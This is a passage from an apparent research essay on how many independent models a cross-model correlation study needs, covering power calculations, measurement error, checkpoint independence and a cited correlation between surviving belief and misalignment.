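where r is the true correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives an 80% chance of finding the correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

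| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

Imprecise measurements increase the number of models needed. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but only half of the variation in the resistance scores and 80% of the variation in the representation scores reflect real differences between models. The expected correlation between the measured scores is then 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32, and the researchers would need 77 models instead of 29.

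The models also have to be reasonably independent. Ten checkpoints from one training run, or five sizes from one family, share their data and most of their design, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Comparing facts within one model is easier, but it doesn't show how models differ from each other. *Knowingly Wrong* made this kind of comparison with 12 facts and found a correlation of 0.77 between surviving belief and misalignment on one set of questions. A 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.35 to 0.93.

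Few researchers could fine-tune 77 large language models many times each, but doing this with small networks should be feasible. Xue and colleagues tested 150 small transformers. Researchers could use Park's tasks to train 64 networks with different training mixtures, and more by varying the seed.
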